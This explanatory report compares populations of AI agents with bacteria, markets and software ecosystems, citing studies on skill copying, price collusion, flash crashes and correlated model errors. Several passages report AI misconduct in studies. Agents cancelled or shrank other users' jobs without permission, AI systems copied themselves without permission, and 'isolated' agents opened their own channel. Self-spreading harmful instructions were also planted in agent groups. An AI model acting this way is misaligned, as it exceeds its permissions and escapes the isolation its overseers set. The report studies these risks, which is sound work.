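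Cheating also occurs outside the laboratory. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) reports that many natural soil and pond communities contain bacteria that make little or none of one iron-collecting molecule. Many of these bacteria can take up several versions of the molecule made by others. Producers are partly protected when they make versions that the local cheats can't use.

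Among agents, the public goods would be work such as testing a shared tool, correcting a bad instruction or writing up a solution. This work uses tokens and mostly helps strangers. An agent whose principal pays for the tokens and gets nothing back has a reason to read without contributing. The comparison therefore predicts poor upkeep on large open platforms and better upkeep in small groups whose members keep meeting one another. It fits the instructions themselves less well, because a thousand agents can read the same file without using it up, while digested protein is gone once a cell eats it. Freeloaders therefore do less damage among agents. Unlike bacteria, principals can also write contracts that require contributions.

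### The Black Queen hypothesis

In the card game Hearts, players try to avoid being left with the queen of spades. The Black Queen hypothesis takes its name from that card. It proposes that microbes lose costly functions when their neighbors supply the product anyway. The process, as *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes it, has three steps:

1. A helper makes something that the whole community needs, such as an amino acid, and some of it leaks out.
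2. A mutation destroys a neighbor's ability to make the same thing. The neighbor lives on the leak and saves the cost, so its descendants spread.
3. As helpers become rarer, the supply shrinks until losing the function no longer pays. Some helpers therefore remain.

*Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* stresses that the helpers are passive, though the result can look like teamwork. They help only because they leak substances that other microbes use. The leaking may do them no harm, and the dependence can develop between unrelated species.

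But losing the ability to make a nutrient helps a cell only if the supply from outside is large enough. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* followed single cells of *E. coli* that could no longer make certain amino acids. Their normal neighbors leaked so little that the mutants grew poorly. Mutants that clustered together did even worse because they drained the same small supply, whereas clustering protects cells that produce a public good. The mutants had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when the leak exceeded a threshold.

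Agents could lose functions in a similar way. If a public service summarizes documents cheaply and reliably, a developer has little reason to maintain a separate summarizer. The hypothesis predicts that specialization in an open population will come partly from such omissions, and that many agents will come to depend on a few suppliers. This dependence should be less permanent than in bacteria, since a developer can reinstall a function in minutes. But no study seems to have measured how often agents lose functions this way.

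### Skills that spread like genes

Bacteria can pick up useful genes from unrelated species instead of waiting for mutations of their own. The genes often travel on small rings of DNA called plasmids, and antibiotic resistance spreads this way. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares plasmids to the tools that an agent loads while running. An agent that meets a problem it can't solve fetches the description of a suitable tool and can drop the tool afterward.

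The best data are on skills, which are instruction files, often with short programs attached, that teach an agent to do a particular job. Zhu, Guo and colleagues examined 137,470 skills in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) and found that two thirds were near-copies or adaptations of at least one other. In 95 percent of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Grouping the matches left about 56,000 distinct skills.

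In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated history of each file to reconstruct who copied skills from whom on GitHub. The data cover 2.19 million cases of a project acquiring a skill in the skill format's first ten months. One web design skill reached 972 projects through chains of up to 12 copies. Projects usually copied whole catalogs, and a small number of sources accounted for almost all the copying, while most projects passed nothing on. The method dated copies well, but it named the true source in only 27 percent of the cases Seddik could check. It usually credited a large catalog, so the figures are better evidence of who distributes skills than of who writes them.

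Copied skills, like plasmids, soon diverge from their source. Only 20.9 percent of copies adopted a later edit to the original. Seddik contrasts this with copied code files, which adopt security fixes from their source in 47 to 84 percent of cases. The comparison is a little unfair, since a security fix is more urgent than an ordinary edit, but it suggests that a correction to a popular skill will not reach most of the agents using it.

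The changes that do occur are less like mutation, which happens at random rather than for a purpose. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills and found that most changed little after their creation, even though the sample excluded skills with three or fewer recorded changes. When developers did edit a skill, they mostly added to it or refined it, usually to improve how it worked or to make it easier for an agent to find.

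All three studies traced files in developers' projects, and people may have done most of the copying. There is much less evidence of agents teaching one another directly. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes agents on public platforms sharing workflows and building on one another's posts without a coordinator. One agent published a method for turning email into podcasts and received repeated suggestions for improving it. The paper treats this as consistent with social learning, which is a weaker finding than agents working better afterward.

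Harmful instructions can spread too. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas that encourage their own repetition. They did this in a team of six agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs. Some ideas spread, but harmful ones spread less readily than harmless ones. The content often drifted because agents restated it in their own words and blended it with their existing instructions. A brief warning made agents almost immune, a defense that bacteria lack. *Mind Viruses* calls the risk "real but currently limited", and most of the models it tested are now at least a generation old.

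Whether such an idea keeps spreading depends on how many agents each carrier meets. If one meeting in ten passes it on, a carrier has to meet more than ten others on average. That average can mislead, because a few carriers may cause most of the spread. In 12 simulated outbreaks, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 53 percent of the 318 affected agents passed nothing on and that the most active fifth caused 69 percent of the spread. Skills on GitHub spread just as unevenly. A forecaster of an open population therefore needs to know which members are copied most. Both experiments began with content that researchers had planted, so they can't show how often harmful instructions arise and spread in ordinary use.

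### Selection or design

Nobody plans the changes in bacteria, whereas developers change agents on purpose. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* summarizes. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. The microbial comparison belongs to the "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

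Scholars disagree about how close AI is to that scenario. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that current AI evolution is domesticated, because people set the benchmarks and control the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in experiments, and that waiting for clearer signs would be reckless. But they accept that this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution. Unlike their case for precaution, a forecast based on microbes depends on the ecosystem scenario having arrived.

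Anyone can copy the instructions and tools that make up an agent's skills, nobody approves the copies, and popular ones spread. But a handful of companies control what goes into the leading models. The microbial comparison should therefore be more useful for predicting how skills spread than for predicting how agents' underlying abilities change.

It is a poor guide to speed in either case. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose environment has suddenly changed. Under natural selection alone, the population adapts only as members that already behave well multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. When members can pass on what they have learned, the population no longer depends on those rare individuals. Members that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt fastest, provided they learn well enough.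 But if they judge the variants by the wrong measure, more searching only brings them to the wrong behavior sooner. The 84 generations that Goldford and colleagues' bacteria went through are therefore no basis for estimating how long a population of agents will take to settle.

A population of AI agents that appears to organize itself may also have a central designer. Moltbook is a social network with thousands of AI agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), every agent on it fetched the same instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and carried it out as a checklist. When the site's operators redesigned the file around March 1, 2026, posts fell by 48 percent, although the comparison covers only four days after the change. No one can rewrite the instructions of every microbe in a community, so a forecaster should check whether a platform has such a file before comparing it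 to a microbial community.

Agents can also notice what is happening to their group and object to it. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. The study covered what agents wrote but not what they then did, so it can't show that the objections stopped anyone. If objections do work, agents could limit cheating and harmful copying within hours, without waiting for selection to remove the members responsible.

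## Markets

Some bacteria live on one another's leftovers without ever agreeing on terms, but people who depend on strangers usually pay them. AI agents with different principals could do the same. Economists have long studied what makes such trade work, and some of their results suggest that traders need to understand surprisingly little.

### How prices coordinate strangers

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has, and his answer was the price. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without hearing about the mine. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, restate Hayek's question for one market, where buyers know only what a good is worth to them and sellers know only what it costs them.

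Suppose three buyers value an hour of computing at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can each supply one hour at a cost of $2, $5 and $7. At a price of $6, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers and the others stay out. The total gain is $11, because the buyers get $18 of value that costs $7 to supply. If the $10, $8 and $4 buyers had instead been paired with the $7, $5 and $2 sellers respectively, all six people would have traded but gained only $8 in total. Economists define a market's efficiency as the share of the greatest possible gain that it achieves, which is 73 percent in the second case. Each person only has to compare the price with their own value or cost for the group to reach the full $11, so nobody needs to know all six numbers.

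Prices can do this only under certain conditions. Buyers and sellers need separate owners; otherwise nobody has a reason to charge or to economize. The good must come in units that are useful on their own. The parties must be able to recognize each other, and someone must enforce their agreements.

In human markets, the law does much to secure the last two conditions, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents*. People and companies have registered identities, and courts can make them pay. AI agents had no comparable system in 2025, and Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to build one. A registered person or company could be legally responsible for everything an agent does, although few legal systems hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee. Or agents could become legal persons, with their own assets that a court could seize.

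### Traders that bid at random

*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a course on program trading in which students wrote programs to buy and sell an unnamed good. The students wanted to compete against their teacher, so Sunder and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote a one-line strategy. As a seller, the program asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to it. It had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximize its profit.

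In a simulated market, twelve copies of a trading program, six buying and six selling, achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as a market of human students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for an error in their software before publishing the result in 1993.

The rules of the auction explain much of this. Suppose one seller has a cost of 0, one buyer has a value of 1, and each names a random price in between. The bid exceeds the ask half the time, so one round has an expected efficiency of 50 percent. If they get four rounds, the chance that they never trade falls to 1 in 16. Another rule gives priority to the highest bid. In the computing example, if both buyers bid at random up to their limits, the $4 buyer would outbid the $8 buyer only a quarter of the time. According to Sunder, binding bids and this priority rule together raise the lowest possible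 expected efficiency from zero to 75 percent, and letting sellers name prices too raises it to 81 percent.

Gjerstad and Shachat think Gode and Sunder's experiment does not show that the rules of a market matter more than the minds of its traders, as a forecaster might infer. Prices in the simulations never really settled, and their standard deviation within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders. The random traders also refused any deal that would lose them money. Gode and Sunder treated this as a budget limit imposed by the market, but no market organizer knows what a good is worth to each buyer or can stop buyers from overpaying. When the simulated traders could accept losses, the market stopped being efficient.

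The criticism still allows a narrower conclusion, that good rules can replace much of a trader's cleverness but not the ability to recognize a bad deal. Gode and Sunder's programs had this ability because someone had entered the exact value of every unit. An AI agent usually has to work out from a few sentences what its principal wants and what that is worth.

### Agents as buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A restaurant customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music, and the customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement. If the customer valued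 the meal at $20 and paid $10, the gain was $10, but the same meal at a restaurant without the live music was a loss of $10.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses. The commercial models did worse with ordinary keyword search, but still better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

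The agents made worse choices when they had more options. When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never choosing the third. In such a market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price, so prices no longer guide buyers' or sellers' decisions.

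These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait and compare offers. A market that collected all offers and showed them together could also remove much of the bias, because the stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results. Sunder similarly suggests that auctions may be more efficient when they gather bids before matching them.

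Hadfield and Koh report that independent AI agents in repeated pricing games settle on prices above the competitive level. The studies they cite include one of language models by Sara Fish and colleagues. Two sellers can keep prices high without discussing it. Suppose each earns $10 a round while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $18 once, but then both cut their prices and earn $4 each a round. Undercutting earns more if the game lasts one or two rounds. Over three rounds, undercutting in the first round earns $26, while keeping the price high earns $30.

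High prices can also result from poor learning. An agent that tried a low price a few times and did badly by chance may never try it again. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which forcing agents to explore more moved prices back toward the competitive level. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Better learners should be less likely to give up on low prices after a few unlucky results, but they may also be better at recognizing that a price war is unprofitable.

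### Cheaper trade and cheaper management

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents will make markets much cheaper to use, because they could do most of the work of arranging and monitoring a deal at very low cost. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and start them months early, because its time costs little. Companies would then buy some of what they now produce themselves.

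Cheaper coordination inside companies would have the opposite effect, as Klein and Wieczorek pointed out. Suppose a company needs a document checked. Organizing the job internally costs $3, and finding, instructing and monitoring an outsider costs $5, so the company does the job itself. If AI lowers the internal cost to $2 and the cost of using an outsider to $1, the company will buy the service. But if the internal cost falls to $0.50, the company will still do the job itself, even though using an outsider has become five times cheaper. Evidence that agents are good at negotiating covers only the cost of using an outsider.

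Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect the internal cost to fall a lot. Agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, developers can try to train them not to shirk, and a company can copy what one agent has learned to all the others. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate in many industries.

Some costs of trade will probably fall slowly. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and it is hard to tell an agent about all of them. Hadfield and Koh cite a model of matching in which agents can search through an unlimited number of people but represent their principals slightly wrongly. In the model, when people differ in enough ways, a person does better by meeting just two candidates than by using such an agent.

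Easier trade can also create new problems. If agents make applying for a job almost effortless, employers receive far more applications and have more trouble finding the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees and limits. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, already lets website owners charge agents that collect their pages. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall. The more definite prediction about how agents will organize is that open markets will need gatekeepers.

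### Trade without instructions

*Magentic Marketplace* and the pricing games assigned agents the roles of buyer and seller. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would start to trade without such roles. They created worlds of six agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, and gave them no social or economic strategy. The agents could send messages, vote and give one another energy. Each started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, so an agent that gained none would run out by day 13 of the 25-day run. Agents could create energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, which yielded 14, 22 or 34 units. Each world had three puzzles a day.

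In 12 of these worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, including 18 loans and 29 gifts or other payments that helped a struggling agent continue. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers. In a separate world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but never transferred anything. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single world, and its agents still had energy left when they reached a limit on model calls, so perhaps none of them needed help.

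All 12 worlds held elections. In half of them the winner assigned the puzzles, and in the other half the winner had no power and the system assigned them at random. Giving the winner power made access to work and energy more unequal, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, but puzzles went unassigned on nearly three fewer days. In the worlds where the winner had power, agents began to promise access to puzzles and to trade it for votes.

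In another four worlds, energy no longer affected whether an agent could continue. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in comparable worlds, but the agents made 36 promises of access to puzzles. They apparently bargained over whatever was scarce and useful. The bargaining looked more like politics than a market when one agent controlled the work.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

People's agents will often share something that has no price, such as a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of handling this: one agent served every user, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. It tested both arrangements in 77 scenarios, usually running each one 20 times per scenario.

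There were four settings. Researchers shared a limited token budget for their computing jobs, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint order or booking. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models in the first three. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other figures are percentages of the best possible score.

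| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders, the single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in several ways. In the token setting, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as groups grew from 4 to 16 agents. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

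The joint orders failed for a simpler reason. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached its working context. Paliskara and colleagues blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. When they repeated Opus 5's failed runs, 73 percent succeeded with this rule and 46 percent without it. As in Gode and Sunder's auctions, a small change to the rules greatly changed how the same traders performed.

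These results are good evidence that separate agents waste shared resources when nobody sets rules for them. They are weaker evidence about markets, because the agents had no prices and little protection for what belonged to their users. In one scenario, four researchers shared a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. A market version, which Paliskara and colleagues did not test, would give each researcher 25 million tokens and let the agents trade. An agent with an urgent job could then buy tokens from one whose job could wait, and no agent could cancel another's work.

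The single agent could also read everyone's requests and had no reason to doubt them, an advantage it would often lack outside an experiment. Rival companies wouldn't share their plans so freely, and people who know that one agent divides the budget may exaggerate how urgent their work is. Users who do trust a common authority may still be able to keep their own agents. In the token setting, teams of Claude agents with a lead that ranked jobs by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight.

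### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. E-minis are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that each minute the program sold 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. A sale of that size would usually take five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but this one took about 20 minutes.

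FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program begins to sell |
| 2:45 p.m. | It has sold about 35,000 contracts, and a second crisis begins in individual shares |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steady and begin to recover |
| 2:51 p.m. | The program finishes, having sold into a rising market for the last few minutes |

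At its lowest point during the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. It ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The program's own sales could raise trading volume, which would then make it sell more. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed those contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived. By 2:45, sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts, and buyers who wanted to keep them had bought about 50,000. Short-term traders had to buy the rest.

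Hadfield and Koh use the crash to warn about copied agents whose mistakes coincide. If 100 agents each misjudge a price by about $10 and their errors are independent, their average is off by only about $1. In general, when *n* agents have errors of typical size *σ* and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the typical error of the average is

*σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the average of the 100 agents is off by about $3.30. Adding more agents barely helps, since the error cannot fall below *σ*√*ρ*, or about $3.16. A monoculture, with a correlation close to 1, would do little better than a single agent.

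The crash is only partial evidence for this danger. It began with one large order, and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. That doesn't fit the idea that many similar programs suddenly changed their behavior together.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a more direct example. In its experiment, nine identical AI agents had to choose between resource A, which could serve six of them, and resource B, which could serve two. All nine saw a record that A had recently worked. In all 24 runs of one condition with Anthropic's Haiku model, every agent chose A, so six succeeded, three failed and B went unused. If each agent had instead chosen A with probability 3/4, about 7.4 would have succeeded on average.

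A price could separate such agents if they bought places one at a time and each sale made the next place at A more expensive, until B became the better deal. But if identical agents treat a falling price as a reason to sell, they will all sell. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger depends on how varied the agents are, how closely their actions are linked and how much infrastructure they share, more than on their intelligence alone. Gong's model is simplified and still needs testing, but a forecaster can check these three features before a crash. The five-second pause suggests also checking whether anything can stop trading when prices move too fast.

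### Where agents will and won't use prices

Markets are a good analogue for agents that work for many principals and exchange things that are useful on their own, such as computing time, data or a finished translation. Buyers rather than managers will probably decide who works, and agents will probably specialize in whatever people pay for. The population can grow very large because no member has to keep track of the rest. Its typical failures will probably be high prices, floods of requests that take little effort to send, and agents that all act at once. Where agents can change their names or break agreements without consequences, trade will probably shrink until it happens only on platforms that can exclude them.

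Markets are a weak comparison for agents within one company's project. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have used prices among the agents in their mathematics projects, and they had little reason to. Each company pays for all its agents, so a payment between them would only move the company's own money around. The work is also hard to price, because a lemma in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is worth little until other agents prove the statements around it. Agents also do not need prices to decide what to do next, because they can look it up in the shared graph. Prices would be more useful for dividing computing power between a company's separate projects, because chip hours are largely interchangeable and each team knows best how badly it needs them.

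OpenAI's unplanned group was between these cases. Its members had separate tasks, scores and budgets, which gave them something to trade. But they had no currency and no reliable way to enforce a promise, so recruiters had to rely on persuasion to get agents to risk their own results for the group.

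## Software ecosystems

People can also build on one another's work without paying or meeting. A programmer who needs an app to display dates will usually install a package, a bundle of code that someone else wrote and gave away. That package often relies on other packages, which rely on others. A software ecosystem consists of the packages, their maintainers, their users and the standards that make the packages compatible. Nobody runs the whole ecosystem, though companies run parts of it, such as the registries from which programmers download packages.

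AI agents are software, and they depend on models, tools and instruction files that other people supply. Some findings about software therefore apply to agents almost directly, while findings about ants or bacteria rely more on analogy.

### How much rests on a few packages

The main package registry for JavaScript, the programming language of most websites, is npm. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, mapped it as of April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. The average package listed only 2.8 dependencies, which are other packages it needs to work. But those had dependencies of their own, so anyone who installed an average package was trusting about 80 others and their roughly 40 maintainers.

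The damage one faulty package can do depends on how dependencies are distributed, which an average doesn't show. If ten packages form five separate pairs, with one member of each pair depending on the other, a faulty package can break at most one other. If five packages all depend on a sixth, there are still five dependencies, but a fault in the sixth can break all five. npm is closer to the second arrangement. At least 134,774 packages, about a fifth of the registry, depended directly or indirectly on each of the five most influential ones. Twenty maintainers together could affect more than half of all packages.

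Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, found even stronger concentration in PyPI, Python's main package registry. About 720 of its 718,750 packages, or 0.1 percent, accounted for roughly 80 percent of the effect that changes in maintenance would have on the ecosystem. The 80 percent figure comes from a model of how such changes spread, so it is less certain than a count of dependencies.

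About half of the 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month have only one maintainer, according to the blog Open Source Security (2025).

Software can be copied freely, which helps explain the concentration. A popular package can serve any number of users without filling up the way a restaurant does, and each new user makes it a little better tested, which attracts more. The same is true of models, tools and skills for agents, and a few catalogs already supply almost all the skills that projects copy on GitHub. A forecaster should therefore expect thousands of agents that look different to be built from a small number of shared components.

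### The removal of left-pad

The npm package left-pad was an 11-line function that added characters to the left of a piece of text, for example turning 7 into 007. Its author, Azer Koçulu, also had a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. The company that ran the registry sided with Kik. On March 22, 2016, Koçulu removed kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad, without warning the developers who depended on them.

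According to npm, installations began to fail shortly after 2:30 p.m., at a rate of hundreds per minute. InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016) lists Babel, Atom, Ember and React Native among the affected projects. Most of their developers had probably never chosen left-pad, because their projects depended on it through other packages.

Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, published an identical function under the same name, with the version number 1.0.0. Many installations still failed because line-numbers, a package that Babel and Atom relied on, required exactly version 0.0.3, and the registry's rules did not let anyone reuse an old version number. The company restored 0.0.3 from a backup two and a half hours after the trouble began, so most of the delay came from restoring the version number rather than replacing the code.

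Afterwards, npm let authors freely remove a version only within 24 hours of publishing it. After that, staff checked whether the removal would break anyone else's installation. This protected users from authors' removals but gave the company more control. In January 2018, the company mistakenly removed a user and blocked all 102 of that user's packages, according to npm's *Incident report* (2018).

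The number of maintainers behind an average package almost doubled over the three years to 2018, so developers did not become much less dependent on strangers. The number did level off around 2016, which Zimmermann and colleagues tentatively attribute to the left-pad incident.

Agents could probably replace 11 missing lines even faster than Westland did. They would have more trouble if they lost something they could not rewrite, such as the model they run on, a private database or permission to use a service. To judge how fragile a population is, a forecaster should ask how long its members would need to replace each shared component, as well as how many of them use it.

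### Work without managers or prices

Benkler (2002) argued in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* that open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is an example of a third way to coordinate production. Economists had long assumed that people either follow managers as employees or respond to prices as individuals. In the third way, which Benkler calls peer production, contributors choose their own tasks. They often know their skills, interests and free time better than any manager could, so their choices can match people to work well.

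Benkler argues that whether peer production can succeed depends less on a project's total cost than on three conditions: the work must split into independent pieces, the pieces must be small enough to attract contributors, and combining the results must take little effort.

Suppose a program needs 10,000 hours of work. Three thousand volunteers would each give 5 hours, and another 40 would each give 50. If the work splits into 5-hour pieces, there are more than enough people. If every piece takes 50 hours, only 40 people will take one, and they supply 2,000 hours. However, if each of the 2,000 small pieces takes half an hour to check and fit in, somebody has to contribute another 1,000 hours of less enjoyable work.

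These conditions apply to agents, but the reasons for volunteering mostly do not. Agents have no spare time to donate, and their principals pay for every token. Copies of one model also have the same skills, so self-selection would reveal little hidden talent among them. Letting agents choose tasks still takes less of a manager's attention than assigning them.

The first Fermat team met Benkler's conditions unusually well, because its graph split the theorem into small statements and Lean checked each proof with little effort. The 40 strangers who wrote a discussion paper together had no such check, and their paper lacked coherence. If agents' work is hard to check in pieces, someone will probably have to take charge of combining it, even if the agents choose their tasks freely.

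### Systems that copy their makers

Conway (1968), in *How do committees invent?*, argued that an organization designs systems that copy its communication structure. A group has to divide the work before it can design anything large, and two teams can make their parts fit closely only if they can talk to each other. When managers choose the teams, they therefore rule out designs that require close coordination between teams that can't communicate.

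In an account on dotat.at, Conway says Harvard Business Review rejected his paper because he had not proved its claim. Later research gave the claim some support. Softpanorama describes a Harvard Business School study in which distributed teams tended to make more modular products, with parts that depend less on one another.

The basic sepsis team, whose coders could not message one another, fits the claim, and so does the first Fermat team, which produced duplicate lemmas. But in the Fermat project, the structure of a proof also shaped how the agents communicated, because Prove2Me's designers used it as the basis for their communication.

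If forecasters know which agents can message one another and which files they share, they can use Conway's claim to predict where the product will have gaps or repeated parts. The prediction should hold for less time than in a company, since a developer can open a new channel between agents in minutes. Agents may also open one themselves, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July.

### The danger of monoculture

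In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered computing as a whole. Nearly all personal computers ran Windows, so one flaw could expose most of them to the same attack. They compared this to a field of identical plants, which one disease can destroy. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, they recommended that governments treat competition policy as part of security policy.

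Suppose an organization has 100 computers, and each operating system has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous flaw this year. If all the computers run one system, the organization has a 10 percent chance of losing all 100. If it splits them equally among five systems with independent flaws, the chance of losing all 100 falls to 0.001 percent (0.1⁵), but the chance of losing at least 20 rises to 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The average loss is 10 computers in both cases, so diversity is most useful where a total failure would be far worse than several partial ones.

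One objection to diversity is that it makes each system harder to defend. If the same security staff must look after five systems, each system might have a 15 percent chance of a disastrous flaw, and the average loss would rise to 15 computers. Staff can also repair identical computers with a single update.

Another objection is that a supplier can vary its product without giving up its monopoly. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft had announced "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista that year. An attack that relies on a program's memory layout on one computer may then fail on another. Geer felt vindicated. The change supports the report's diagnosis, but it also weakens the case for government intervention, because Microsoft could add some diversity by itself.

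### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Developers can vary copies of an AI model by giving them different instructions or raising the temperature setting, which makes their output more random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite research in which such changes did not make the code one model wrote much more varied. Their own study tested the other obvious approach, using different models.

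Kim and colleagues measured the faults that pairs of models share by taking the multiple-choice questions both models got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared faults because two accurate models will agree on many right answers.

| Source of the answers | Models | Expected by chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 13% | 42% |
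| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 33% | 60% |

Models from the same company were more alike. More accurate models were also more alike, even when they came from different companies, so progress in AI could make populations less diverse. Most of these models are now old, but newer tests have had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

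*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same arithmetic as the formula for copied traders' errors, but expresses the result as a number of votes. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *φ*, the models are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models of this kind could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human judges were worth 5.8 votes on the same questions.

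Correlations between pairs can still miss the worst case, in which every model fails, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows. Consider two groups of three models, each answering four questions:

| Question | Models wrong in the first group | Models wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

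In both groups, each model gets half the questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, which is the rate expected if their errors were independent. But only the first group has a question that every model gets wrong, and no vote among the models can produce the right answer to that question.

Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Some problems may also be faulty, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists as a possible cause of shared errors.

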